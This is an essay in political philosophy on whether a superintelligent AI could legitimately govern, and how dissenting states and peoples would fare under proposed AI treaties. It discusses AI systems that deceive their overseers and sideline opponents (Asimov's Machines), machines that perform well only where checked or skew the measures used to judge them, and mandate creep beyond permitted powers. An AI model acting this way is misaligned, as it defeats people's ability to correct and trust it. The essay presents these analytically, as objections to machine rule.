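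In the same article, Raz wrote that "to exist authorities must be knowable", meaning that subjects must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether their authorities are legitimate. Kirby finds that other parts of Raz's work conflict with this requirement, and argues that Raz has to choose. Dropping the requirement would allow a machine to have authority over people who have no idea whether it is any good, while keeping it means they need some way to find out. Awa can look at her catch over ten years, but most subjects of a world government couldn't check its economic policy that way. Daniel Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that obeying an expert makes sense only if it doesn't leave people with problems very similar to the ones the expert was supposed to solve. Someone who can't judge economic policy may find it just as hard to judge whether the machine is good at it.

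### "What makes you boss?"

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he denies that this gives them authority. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. Knowing the city better than the taxi driver, for example, doesn't entitle a passenger to take the wheel.

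Estlund and Bryan Caplan debated in Cato Unbound in November 2006 whether to give economists or university graduates more political power. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy*, Estlund says that even if the economists do know best, some reasonable citizens could doubt it, so it would be wrong to impose their decisions on everyone on the ground that they know best. He adds in *On Bosses* that "What makes you boss?" can have a good answer, but that "because I know best" isn't one. Caplan replies in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that this answer is a lot better than "because there are more of us".

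A defender of machine rule can go further than Caplan. Reasonable people doubt economists because economists disagree with each other and have often been wrong. They would have much less reason to doubt a machine that had predicted every recession for thirty years. The defender can also argue that some reasonable people doubt majority rule, so if their doubts are enough to disqualify a ruler, they also disqualify democracy.

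The first reply works against doubts about competence. But somebody could accept that the machine is always right about recessions and still think that people should run their own affairs, and thirty more years of good forecasts would give her no reason to change her mind. The second reply is harder to answer. A democrat can say that majority rule offers the losers something, since their votes counted as much as anyone else's and, unlike the machine's subjects, they can try again at the next election.

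The defender could also use the weakest definition of authority in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which includes no duty to obey. Saving 4.8 million children might well justify a machine in seizing the vaccine factories, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to obey the machine's decisions about schools.

### The kindly master

Philip Pettit's objection is that a slave with a kindly master is still unfree. The slave may never be whipped and may get everything he asks for, but the master could start whipping him tomorrow and nobody would stop him. Pettit also uses the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* (1879), whose husband indulges her but has the power to forbid her almost anything. Rost writes that, on this view, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor dominates its citizens unless they have effective control over it.

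The defender can reply that Nora's husband might change his mind, whereas a machine with fixed goals couldn't. Gravity is far stronger than any of us, but nobody says it dominates us, and on this view the machine would be similar. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) gives this reply some support by arguing that the standards people use to judge human rulers don't apply to algorithmic ones "with quite the same force". But it concludes that philosophers need to find new grounds for calling such rule illegitimate. A ruling machine also differs from gravity because it uses judgment, for example to decide which town gets a hospital, and the towns have to live with the result. If its goals are fixed, whoever fixed them has power over people born centuries later.

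A better reply is that the machine would end far more domination than it created. Most people who live at someone else's mercy are at the mercy of a husband, an employer, a landlord or a militia. If the machine protected a woman from all four, she would have one master instead of four, and it would treat her much better. Pettit could accept much of this, because he also wants a state strong enough to protect people from each other. But he would ask why people couldn't have the machine's protection and also the power to remove it.

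Voters might remove the machine by mistake. If they switched it off in a bad year, the children it had been saving would start dying again. Someone who thinks these lives matter more than any form of self-rule will side with the defender, and Pettit has no argument that the deaths would be a minor loss.

### Three machine rulers

Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is set in 2052, when four great computers called the Machines manage the world economy. There is no war or unemployment. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, worries about some small errors, such as World Steel making 20,000 tons too much and the Mexican Canal running two months late. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are making these errors on purpose. The people who lose their posts over these errors belong to a society that opposes the Machines. Since humanity would suffer without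 the Machines, they quietly move these opponents out of the way, doing each of them as little harm as possible. Calvin thinks this is probably wonderful, and Byerley thinks it is horrible.

Byerley and the officials who run the world's four Regions have the formal power to switch the Machines off, but anyone inclined to do so is likely to lose the job that gives him that power. The Machines also fail Raz's test, even though people do better by following them. When Byerley asks about the errors, he gets no explanation, because the truth might hurt people. Almost nobody knows that the Machines have taken charge, which keeps people from judging whether they should have.

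The Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's novels of 1987 to 2012, is much more attractive. Superintelligent Minds run its giant spaceships and artificial worlds, and its human citizens live for centuries without money and with hardly any laws. The Minds leave them free to change their bodies, their sex and their homes, so the Culture meets Raz's independence condition better than any real state does. In his essay "A Few Notes on the Culture" (1994), Banks says that anyone may call a vote on any issue, and that all the people and machines affected by the issue may take part. When the Culture goes to war, citizens who object break away and form their own society.

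So people can vote and leave, unlike Asimov's characters. But only other Minds could remove a Mind that refused to go. The Minds do watch each other in the novels, and they shun one ship because it reads people's thoughts without permission. In *Excession* (1996), however, a group of Minds secretly provokes a war with a cruel alien species, for what they consider good reasons. Other Minds grow suspicious, but the human citizens don't get a vote. Pettit would say that the citizens' freedom depends on the Minds' goodwill.

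In the contest world *Core Central*, which CSER summarises under the name "Meraki", a supercomputer lies underground in Marie Byrd Land, a part of Antarctica that no country claims. It directs continental and regional computers called Cores, which administer local life. Most people rarely notice them. The Cores are too alien for people to talk to, so robots called Avatars act as go-betweens and work as teachers, doctors and diplomats. The Future of Life Institute describes a world that eventually moves "beyond" nation states.

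A UN agency, the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, makes sure that Core Central takes many cultures' values into account. But an AI system created the agency. Some of its officers are human, and others are Avatars, which constantly receive instructions. This is like a company founding its own auditor and staffing it partly with employees who take constant instructions from the finance director.

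CSER's summary doesn't mention anybody who could switch Core Central off or replace it. The site is an odd choice for people who wanted to keep that option, since no country's courts or police have clear jurisdiction there. The regional Cores are largely autonomous because signals take time to travel, so people might be able to disconnect the centre without shutting down every hospital. This could become a real check if the scenario specified who has the right to disconnect the centre.

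### Rost's six conditions

Rost's 2026 preprint gives a more systematic way to examine a machine ruler. It is one author's framework and comes from his own institute, which studies how to govern AI far more capable than people. He discloses this as a competing interest.

Rost begins with a much more modest ruler than Core Central. A constitution limits his "bounded superintelligent authority" to one area, such as checking that states keep a treaty. Lower levels of government keep all their other powers. People can suspend or dissolve the authority, and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that it is at least trying to do its job. He tests each of his six conditions on an existing institution, then applies all six to the authority.

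| Condition | What it asks | Existing case | What Rost finds there | Result for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess its reasons? | COMPAS, software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend | A court let judges consult it, but with warnings | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can others punish it? | Central banks | Mostly works, because legislators can follow inflation | Depends on technical progress |
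| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | The Roman dictator | Worked while other Romans could enforce the six-month limit | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its decisions? | The European Commission | Some domination remains despite many checks | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels can't? | National parliaments' right to object to draft EU laws | Their objections don't bind the Commission | Fails, but better design may help |
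| Institutional resilience | Can society cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Reforms changed less than the crisis called for | Fails, but better design may help |

The machine therefore fails four of the six for structural reasons. If an authority this modest can't pass, a machine with general powers over the whole world is very unlikely to.

Rost's most interesting result is that the checks on a superintelligence fail together. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but its governor still has to testify and politicians can still replace her, so one check makes up for another. With a superintelligence, every check relies on somebody being able to tell whether it is doing a good job. If nobody can, none of the checks work.

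He also explains how a narrow mandate could keep growing. Legislatures see how well the machine checks compliance with the treaty and give it trade disputes too. During a pandemic it acts beyond its powers, and grateful governments approve this afterwards. The boundaries between subjects are vague, so the machine can always connect its own area to the next one. After thirty years it governs everything important, even though elected governments may have approved every step.

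One objection is that the conditions guarantee the result, since they require people to understand their rulers and people by definition can't understand a superintelligence. Rost replies that he didn't design the framework to produce that result, because it gives varied results for existing institutions. This shows that the conditions can distinguish one human institution from another, but the objection is about a superintelligence. Rost also examines each institution on only one condition, so his cases can't show whether any of them would pass all six, and he accepts that real institutions of this kind don't satisfy them perfectly. Under his rule that failing one condition makes a proposal inadequate, most of today's independent agencies might be inadequate too.

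His second reply is better. He admits that the conditions come from democratic theory and asks, for each failure, whether the machine or the theory is at fault. He leaves this open for legitimacy and non-domination. He also considers only a single machine, and suggests that several machines that checked each other, rather like Banks's Minds, might do better.

### What a parliament may hand over

The political theorists Erman and Furendal (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* that the governance of AI should be judged by how people reached the decisions as well as by the results. In *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction*, Erman and Furendal (2023) illustrate this by comparing the European Union's AI Act with Microsoft's internal rules. The two promote much the same values, and Microsoft's rules may turn out to matter more. But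 European citizens are connected to the EU's rules by a chain of elections and delegations, which the people affected by Microsoft's rules lack.

They use this chain to separate two kinds of public body. Citizens give power directly to an *authorized* body, such as a parliament, which sets society's goals. That body can then delegate narrower tasks to a *mandated* one, such as a benefits office. Erman and Furendal think an AI system could perhaps be a mandated body, with a parliament letting it decide who qualifies for welfare under an existing law. It couldn't be an authorized body, however good its decisions were, because the people who have to follow the rules should decide together what the rules are for.

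Someone might object that people could elect a machine just as they elect members of parliament. Erman and Furendal reply that such an election assumes somebody has already set the agenda, which people should set themselves. This reply is a little too simple, because parties and officials largely set the agenda today, and most voters have very little influence over it. Still, voters who dislike every party can start a new one, but they couldn't create a superintelligence to compete with the one in power.

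Their distinction is useful for judging scenarios but harder to apply to the whole world. In *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, Erman and Furendal (2026) ask what people should control, who should have a say and how legitimate global governance should come about. No world parliament exists to give an AI a mandate. National parliaments could each give it one for their own territory, but it would then have no authority over countries that declined. In *Core Central*, delegation even runs the wrong way, because the AI created the public agency that checks it.

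### An order that nobody can check

Even a machine with a proper mandate might have reasons that people can't check. Suppose that in 2058, a machine with authority over dangerous research orders a laboratory in Kisumu, Kenya, to stop work on a malaria vaccine and burn its samples. The director expects the vaccine to save 40,000 children a year. The machine says that the modified virus in the vaccine is three steps away from one that could kill 200 million people. It refuses to name the steps because anyone who read them could follow them.

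The director can't look for a mistake in an argument she hasn't seen. Waiting won't show her whether the machine was right, either. Once the samples are burned, Kenyans will see no plague and no vaccine, whether burning them prevented the plague or there was never going to be one.

They could look at the machine's record instead. Suppose people checked 1,000 of its decisions and all were good. A careless machine with a 1 per cent chance of error in each decision would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of such a record (0.99 to the power of 1,000), so this machine almost certainly isn't careless. But a dishonest machine that knew which decisions people could check would have made good decisions in all 1,000 cases. If Kenyans began with a 10 per cent suspicion that it was that kind of machine, the record gives them no reason to lower it. Rost adds that a superintelligence could influence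 the measures people use to judge it.

A human court with the power to overrule the machine may not help much. If obeying the machine delays the vaccine by ten years, about 400,000 children die. Overruling a correct warning could kill 200 million people, which is 500 times as many. Judges who want to minimise expected deaths should therefore obey if they think the chance of a plague would otherwise be more than 1 in 500. They could be 99 per cent sure that the machine was lying and still let it burn the samples. A machine that wanted to close a laboratory for some other reason would only have to claim that enough people would otherwise die.

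Rost's distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility helps show how people could check the machine's argument. If the three steps are secret but simple, a few trusted virologists could read the argument in a locked room. If no human could follow it, the virologists could still test parts of it. The machine might predict in writing what a secure laboratory would find at the first step, and the virologists could run that experiment along with several others of their own choosing. A rival AI built by different people could search for flaws. These checks would make a bluff much riskier, though a correct prediction about the first step wouldn't prove the third.

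Rost suggests limiting such a machine to areas where people can judge its results. That would work for Awa's fish but would work badly for preventing catastrophes, which is what most hopeful scenarios need a world authority for.

Another possibility is to limit how often the machine can act without explaining itself. The law that gives it its mandate could allow it five unexplained orders a year and require it to publish how many it has given and compensate the people it stops. It would then have to save these orders for the cases it considered most dangerous, and persuade someone that a sixth was necessary. The risk is that a sixth order really is necessary and nobody believes the machine. The rule also works only if people can still stop the machine when it exceeds the limit.

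## Asking what happens to states and peoples that refuse

Kenya's parliament could have voted against giving the machine authority over the country's laboratories because it objected to unexplained orders. But if the vaccine really was three steps from a plague, the plague would have spread to Uganda regardless of the vote.

A scenario therefore has to deal with refusal, and many, including *AI 2027*, don't.

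### Seven things that can happen to a dissenter

| Outcome | What to look for in the text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Staying outside | a place where the authority's orders stop | people who decline the medicine in *To Light* |
| Joining with a veto | a decision that one member can stop | the permanent members of the UN Security Council |
| Autonomy inside | subjects the authority may not touch, and somebody who polices the list | the Swedish-speaking Åland Islands in Finland |
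| Secession | a procedure for leaving, and some account of life afterwards | Britain's departure from the European Union |
| Being bought off | a price, and something the dissenter gives up for it | countries in *AI 2040: Plan A* that follow the rules in return for AI access |
| Being coerced | sanctions, sabotage or soldiers, perhaps under a name like "enforcement" | Iraq after 1991, which had to admit weapons inspectors |
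| Not being mentioned | "all nations" or "humanity" as the subject of "agreed" | the federation in *AI 2027* |

Buying off a government can be hard to tell from coercing it, since both may end with a signed agreement and a payment. In his essay "Coercion" (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick suggested, roughly, asking whether refusing would leave someone worse off than they would normally have been. By this test, a government that can turn down $50 billion and carry on as before has received an offer, while one that would lose trade it already had by refusing has received a threat.

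### What a promise to outsiders is worth

In their note for Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar worry that outsiders who expected somebody else's AI project to become a world government might steal the model, take shortcuts on safety to catch up, or attack the project. They therefore want outsiders to receive major benefits and "credible reassurances" that nobody will violate their sovereignty later. They don't explain what would make the reassurances credible.

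A coalition's reason to keep its promise may disappear once it no longer fears the outsider. Suppose the coalition would gain 10 by breaking the promise, but the outsider could do 50 worth of damage in return, so the coalition keeps its word. Once the coalition has superintelligence, the outsider can do only 1 worth of damage, and the promise depends on the coalition's conscience. Both sides can foresee this when they sign. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders, but Russia annexed Crimea twenty years later.

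The coalition could strengthen the promise in several ways. It could deliver the benefits early, as factories and medicines that work without its permission, though this wouldn't protect anyone's borders. It could require a unanimous vote before acting against an outsider, so that one honest member could stop an attack. Or it could write the promise into the AI's constitution and give outsiders a veto over changes. But outsiders would need to know that the AI would obey its constitution, and Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can yet predict with certainty how an AI would act in a new situation.

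A copy of the AI would be more convincing than any of these, because the outsider might be able to defend itself with it. If it got only a promise, it would be sensible to keep its missiles. But MacAskill and Hadshar are reluctant to give authoritarian states much formal power, so they would presumably hesitate to give them a superintelligence.

### Amodei's coalition

In Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), countries receive the benefits of AI on condition that they support a coalition of democracies. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes the coalition taking the lead in AI by controlling the supply chain, then using that lead to become militarily superior. It shares the benefits with a growing group of supporters. Its rivals are eventually isolated, and do best to stop competing in exchange for the same benefits. The coalition's military superiority gives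 them an additional reason to accept.

Amodei was gentler with individuals. In the essay, as copied with comments by North (2025), he worried about an "opt-out problem", in which people turn down AI's benefits much as some turn down vaccines. He didn't think it would be right to coerce them, and hoped a better understanding of science would change their minds.

Amodei described the coalition in more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He wants membership to become more and more attractive, and staying outside less and less so. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, defend each other, and deny chips to nonmembers. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. He would like the whole world to join eventually. If it doesn't, he expects the coalition to put democracies in the best position to contain the regimes that remain committed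 to repression.

He also says that each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs", but the coalition would have standards for how a government watches and polices its own citizens, which is clearly an internal affair. Such standards needn't be sinister. The European Union sets them for its members' courts and elections, and Britain was free to leave. However, a country that left Amodei's coalition would face a much stronger group of former partners. He compares a war between a nation with powerful AI and one three years behind to Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen.

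Amodei mostly has autocracies in mind when he writes about outsiders. A democracy might also refuse to join, perhaps because its voters dislike AI or American leadership, and it would lose access to the chips too. If it could buy them freely before the coalition formed, the coalition's terms are closer to a threat than an offer by Nozick's test.

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in the magazine Current Affairs, criticises Amodei's plan for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one state's defensive measures can look like aggression to another, so both end up arming. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark argues that the plan is against America's own interests, regardless of its ethics. His main reason is that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so the winner of the race would lose too.

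If these critics are right, a rival that the coalition tries to contain will hurry. Amodei could answer that rivals are hurrying already, and that a coalition with a long lead has time to be careful. But the current lead is much shorter than the three years in Amodei's comparison. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

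### What the draft treaty allows against non-parties

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is unusually explicit about how to treat countries that don't join. Only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Non-parties lose access "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". The draft also encourages parties to use satellites and other intelligence to look for dangerous AI work in non-party countries.

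Any party may take "Protective Actions" against a state if there is credible evidence that it is working toward superintelligence or is about to start. These include sabotaging its computers, seizing its chips and destroying its data centres by military force. Except in emergencies, sanctions and other peaceful measures come first. A party that attacks must publish its reasons, keep the attack proportionate and stop when the threat is over. It may not annex territory or use the attack to change the regime. The other parties agree not to retaliate.

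These limits are worth having. When Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, no treaty like this one set out when they had to stop. But an outsider can't enforce the limits, because only parties to the treaty may complain about misuse of a Protective Action. The Executive Council, which begins with only the United States and China, reviews complaints and can act only by consensus, so if either country did the bombing, it could apparently block a finding against itself.

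The draft also defines the forbidden activity broadly, counting any unauthorised training above 10^24 operations as an attempt to build superintelligence. This would include a non-party that used 2 × 10^24 operations to train a model that designs cancer drugs. The rule that attacks must be proportionate would probably protect that country from being bombed, but the country considering the attack would be the first to judge what was proportionate.

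Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, a party that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice. During that time it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it can still face Protective Actions after it leaves, so leaving doesn't free it from the coalition's rules on AI. Finke recommends only four months' notice, because a government may need to leave quickly if an outsider begins to catch up, and builders have finished a frontier data centre in about that time. Finke also argues that a government is more likely to cheat if the agreement leaves it too little sovereignty. Scher and colleagues worry more that one departure would start a race. Their rule fits better than Finke's if the coalition can actually stop a state that leaves, but not otherwise.

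Member states fare much better under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, than under Scher and colleagues' version. Its council has fifteen members, ten of them elected, and any party can block an amendment to the main text. In Scher and colleagues' version, the United States and China can amend the agreement without anyone else's approval. Yet the two versions have almost the same rules for states that refuse to join, so making a world authority far more democratic for its members need not improve anything for those outside it.

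### Which refusals Rawls would tolerate

In *The Law of Peoples*, John Rawls gives a more general account of when to leave a country alone. He imagines a Muslim country called Kazanistan, where only Muslims may hold the highest offices. It is peaceful, protects basic human rights, lets people practise other religions and consults all its people before making decisions. Rawls calls such a people decent, although it isn't liberal.

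Rawls wants liberal peoples to treat Kazanistan as an equal and not pressure it to change. He thinks a decent people should have the chance to reform itself in its own way. He even thinks liberal governments shouldn't offer it subsidies for becoming more liberal. Amodei's coalition would offer something close to such subsidies by reserving its benefits for countries that meet its standards.

He does not extend this tolerance to outlaw states, which go to war for their own advantage or violate human rights. Other peoples may sanction them, and may intervene by force if the violations are grave enough.

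If Kazanistan refused AI inspections, it wouldn't be attacking anyone or violating anyone's rights. But a superintelligence could be dangerous however decent its builders were, so Kazanistan might destroy the world by accident. Rawls's categories don't really cover this case. His peoples could agree on a new rule against risking everyone's lives, and then treat a state that broke it as an outlaw. Kazanistan could reply that its neighbours' laboratories put it at the same risk. This is a good reply while the neighbours are still building more powerful AI, but a poor one if they have stopped and let inspectors in.

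Kok-Chor Tan objects in *Toleration, Diversity, and Global Justice* (2000) that Rawls tolerates peoples at the expense of dissenters within them. A Kazanistani engineer may want the inspectors and the new medicines, but her government has refused both on her behalf. Rawls requires her government to hear and answer her objection, but not to give her an equal vote.

### Leaving, and never having been asked

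People who disagree with a government might want their whole region to secede. Allen Buchanan, who co-wrote the standard for global institutions discussed earlier, argues in *Secession* (1991) that a group has a unilateral right to secede mainly as a remedy for serious injustice. Christopher Wellman defends a broader right in *A Theory of Secession* (2005), under which a group may leave if both it and the remaining state could perform the functions that justify having a state.

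On Buchanan's view, a world authority that people joined freely and that treated them well would never have to let them leave. Wellman's view would let most members leave, but the right would be weakest for those whose departure would most disrupt the authority. Iceland's departure would hardly affect a world authority over AI. But if the Netherlands left, the authority might no longer be able to control the supply of the most advanced chips, because Dutch factories build the machines that print them.

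A group that secedes may also contain people who want to stay. In October 1995, Quebec narrowly voted against independence from Canada. A few days earlier, the Cree of northern Quebec had held their own referendum, and about 96 per cent had voted to stay with Canada whatever the rest of Quebec decided.

Indigenous peoples like the Cree have a separate claim to be asked. In 2007 the United Nations adopted a declaration on their rights by 144 votes to 4. Under it, governments should consult them in good faith to obtain their "free, prior and informed consent" before passing laws or approving projects that affect them. This means asking them before the decision is made, without threats, and making sure they know what they are agreeing to. The declaration isn't a binding treaty, and governments disagree about how far the consent requirement amounts to a veto. It also gives no right to break up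 a state, so it offers a form of autonomy within one, with a say over particular laws and projects.

In 2021 Norway's Supreme Court ruled that the licences for 151 wind turbines violated the rights of Sami reindeer herders to practise their culture. The turbines were already standing, and they were still running when the herders accepted settlements in 2023 and 2024. A world authority could put Indigenous peoples in the same position if it built monitoring stations before negotiating with them, even if the stations, like the turbines, served a good purpose.

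Isolated peoples are the hardest case, because they can't give informed consent to a world authority they have never heard of, or really refuse it. Campaigners count nearly 200 isolated groups worldwide, most of them in the Amazon. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, have repeatedly driven visitors away with arrows. Telling such groups about a proposal would require contact, and in the past diseases brought by outsiders often killed a large part of a group within a few years.

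A world authority could leave uncontacted peoples such as the Sentinelese alone at almost no risk to anyone else, since they aren't going to build a superintelligence. The harm would fall mostly on the people left alone. A child on North Sentinel may die of an infection that a pill dropped by drone could cure. Better medicine might eventually make contact safe, which would remove the usual medical reason for keeping away. But the islanders have made it clear that they don't want visitors, and that seems a good enough reason to stay away until they change their minds.

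However, even this people, which has nothing to do with any government, now depends on one to keep others out. India bans anyone from approaching the island and patrols the waters around it.

### Letting every community live by its own rules

North Sentinel suggests a more hopeful idea, which is to give every community its own island. Nozick proposed something like this in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought people differ too much for any single society to be best for all of them, so he described a framework in which people can start communities, try to attract members, and leave if they dislike the result. A community can be communist, monastic or devoted to opera, and it can restrict its members in ways that Nozick wouldn't let a state restrict its citizens.

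In Scott Alexander's essay "Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism" (2014), people live on actual islands, and a weak central government called UniGov stops the islands from attacking each other and protects people's right to leave. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) writes that "meta-utopia", a world of many different utopias, has arguably become the closest thing to a consensus about a good future among people who study progress, AI alignment and effective altruism (a movement for doing the most good). He wants communities with strong cultures of their own and borders open enough for people and ideas to move between them.

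This would suit many dissenters. But it needs a central enforcer for at least three reasons.

The first is exit. Suppose a religious community on one island won't let a young man leave because he owes it money for his education. Somebody outside has to decide whether the debt is genuine, and get him off the island if the elders ignore the decision. He also needs another island to take him in. If none will, somebody has to force one to accept him or find him new land, but Ramsahoye notes that existing states own nearly all of it.

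Children also need protection, because they didn't choose their community and may not know that there are others. Nozick thought children should somehow learn about the alternatives, but realised that a strict community might not want them to hear about a sexually free one a hundred miles away. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice Douglas objected that the court should ask the children what they wanted. For UniGov to ask them, it would have to send an inspector into every school.

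Finally, somebody has to stop one island from conquering the rest. If the islands can't do it together, UniGov must be stronger than any of them. It must also inspect the islands to find out who is arming, and sometimes disarm them. Ramsahoye also worries about conquest by persuasion, since AI could help one culture spread until it replaced the others. Aaron Aggarwal writes in his part of the article that the obvious defence is to close borders and filter information, but that this traps the people inside. Protecting a culture from takeover can therefore take away the freedom to leave that made the arrangement attractive.

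One defense, from Nozick, accepts a central authority but limits its job to running the framework, so it wouldn't tell a monastery when to pray. Such an authority does differ from a government that has its own plan for everyone, but it may still need a large army. UniGov, for example, must be able to defeat the strongest island even if it never regulates religion.

In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Chandran Kukathas defends people's freedom to leave a group but opposes having a higher authority impose liberal standards on groups that treat their members badly. He fears the power of such an authority more than he fears the groups. His position removes most of the need for enforcement, but a girl whose parents never taught her to read may get little use from her freedom to leave.

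Ramsahoye hopes that defensive technology will let communities protect themselves, and wants the move to meta-utopia to be voluntary. Even cultures that would like to rule the world might settle for a secure territory of their own. But he thinks the world may have to dismantle regimes that trap their members, using targeted, non-violent interventions. If defences against an expansionist culture fail, he would exclude that culture from the arrangement or possibly even eliminate it. He also says the political structure would need to resemble a democratic world federation, so he doesn't really claim to do without a world authority.

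### A country of 20 million that says no

Suppose a peaceful democracy with 20 million people holds a referendum on joining a world authority over AI. The authority inspects every data centre and pays everyone on Earth an annual dividend of $5,000. The voters reject the inspections and the dividend by 60 per cent to 40. They don't trust the inspectors, and they think a country that depends on somebody else's money will eventually have to do what it is told.

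The country already has 2,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, which would have cost about $60 million at 2025 prices. Running at half their top speed, they could reach the draft treaty's training limit of 10^24 operations in about twelve days.

| Arrangement | If the country refuses inspection | If it refuses the dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's coalition | It keeps its sovereignty if the promise holds, but the promise may not cover its data centres. | It gives up benefits meant to reassure it. |
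| Amodei's coalition | It stays outside, gets no more chips from members and falls behind. | It loses a large part of the reason to join. |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | It may not keep its chips, and it risks sanctions followed by sabotage or attack. | The draft has no universal dividend. |
| Rawls's society of peoples | It is left alone, unless the peoples agree on a new rule about dangerous AI. | It is left alone. |
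| Wellman's right to secede, if it had joined first | It may leave if the others can still control AI without it. | It may leave. |
| Nozick's framework | It lives by its own rules, but somebody still checks that it isn't trapping people or preparing an attack. | It is free to refuse, and its citizens are free to move. |

Refusing the dividend causes little trouble under any of them, because nobody else is worse off. The harder question is what happens to the 8 million people who voted yes, who together lose $40 billion a year. The authority could pay them directly, but their government might see this as an attempt to buy its citizens. If they have to emigrate to collect the money, many will face the same choice as Hume's peasant, though with more to gain by leaving.

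Any authority that promises a worldwide ban has a problem when a state or people refuses inspection. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. By that principle, 2,000 unsupervised chips are a reason to overrule the referendum unless they are too few to break the agreement.

The country might avoid this by selling the chips. If it had no large clusters, inspectors would have little to check, and the authority could watch for new data centres by satellite. A country that wants nothing to do with advanced AI is therefore much easier to tolerate than one that wants to develop it in private.

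This may work for only a few years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls to a third each year. If a dangerous system takes 10^28 operations today, the 2,000 chips could train one within a year after slightly more than five years of such progress. After ten years, a cluster of 16 chips could do it, and the draft treaty leaves clusters of that size unmonitored. The authority would then have to search much smaller buildings. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research into better training methods. A ban would slow the decline, but somebody would also have to monitor the country's researchers.

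If the country still refuses, the authority must choose between leaving a gap in the ban and coercing a peaceful democracy. It could make coercion easier to defend by accepting the same inspections itself, letting the country choose some of the inspectors, and letting it challenge orders in court without having to join. The country would lose control over one kind of machine but keep control of its schools, taxes and army. That is a much smaller loss than joining a world government would bring, though 12 million people would still have voted against it.

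### When there is nowhere outside

For most of history, people who disliked a government could often run away from it. James C. Scott argues in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) that many hill peoples of Southeast Asia descend from people who fled the valley kingdoms to avoid taxes, slavery and conscription. Rulers there needed workers, so a king who treated his subjects too badly could end up with empty rice fields. Scott thinks escape became largely impossible after about 1950, as states acquired better roads, aircraft and communications.

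Fleeing to another country became the main alternative. The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone outside her country of nationality who fears persecution there. If the whole world were one country, nobody could meet that definition. A narrow world authority would leave most asylum intact, but someone who angered the authority would have no foreign government to protect her. The draft treaty promises asylum to people who report dangerous AI work, but it can't offer them a country beyond the reach of both the United States and China.

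Separate countries also make it easier to discover mistakes. West Germany began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around the world. The United States had relatively few cases because Frances Kelsey, a US official, kept asking for better evidence and never approved it. A world regulator might have shown Kelsey's judgement, but if it had approved the drug as West Germany did, every country would have been exposed to it.

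The same argument supports letting a country refuse a world authority's medicines, schools or dividend. If its people turn out to be happier or healthier, everybody else can learn from them. The argument doesn't work for superintelligence if one country's mistake could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it.
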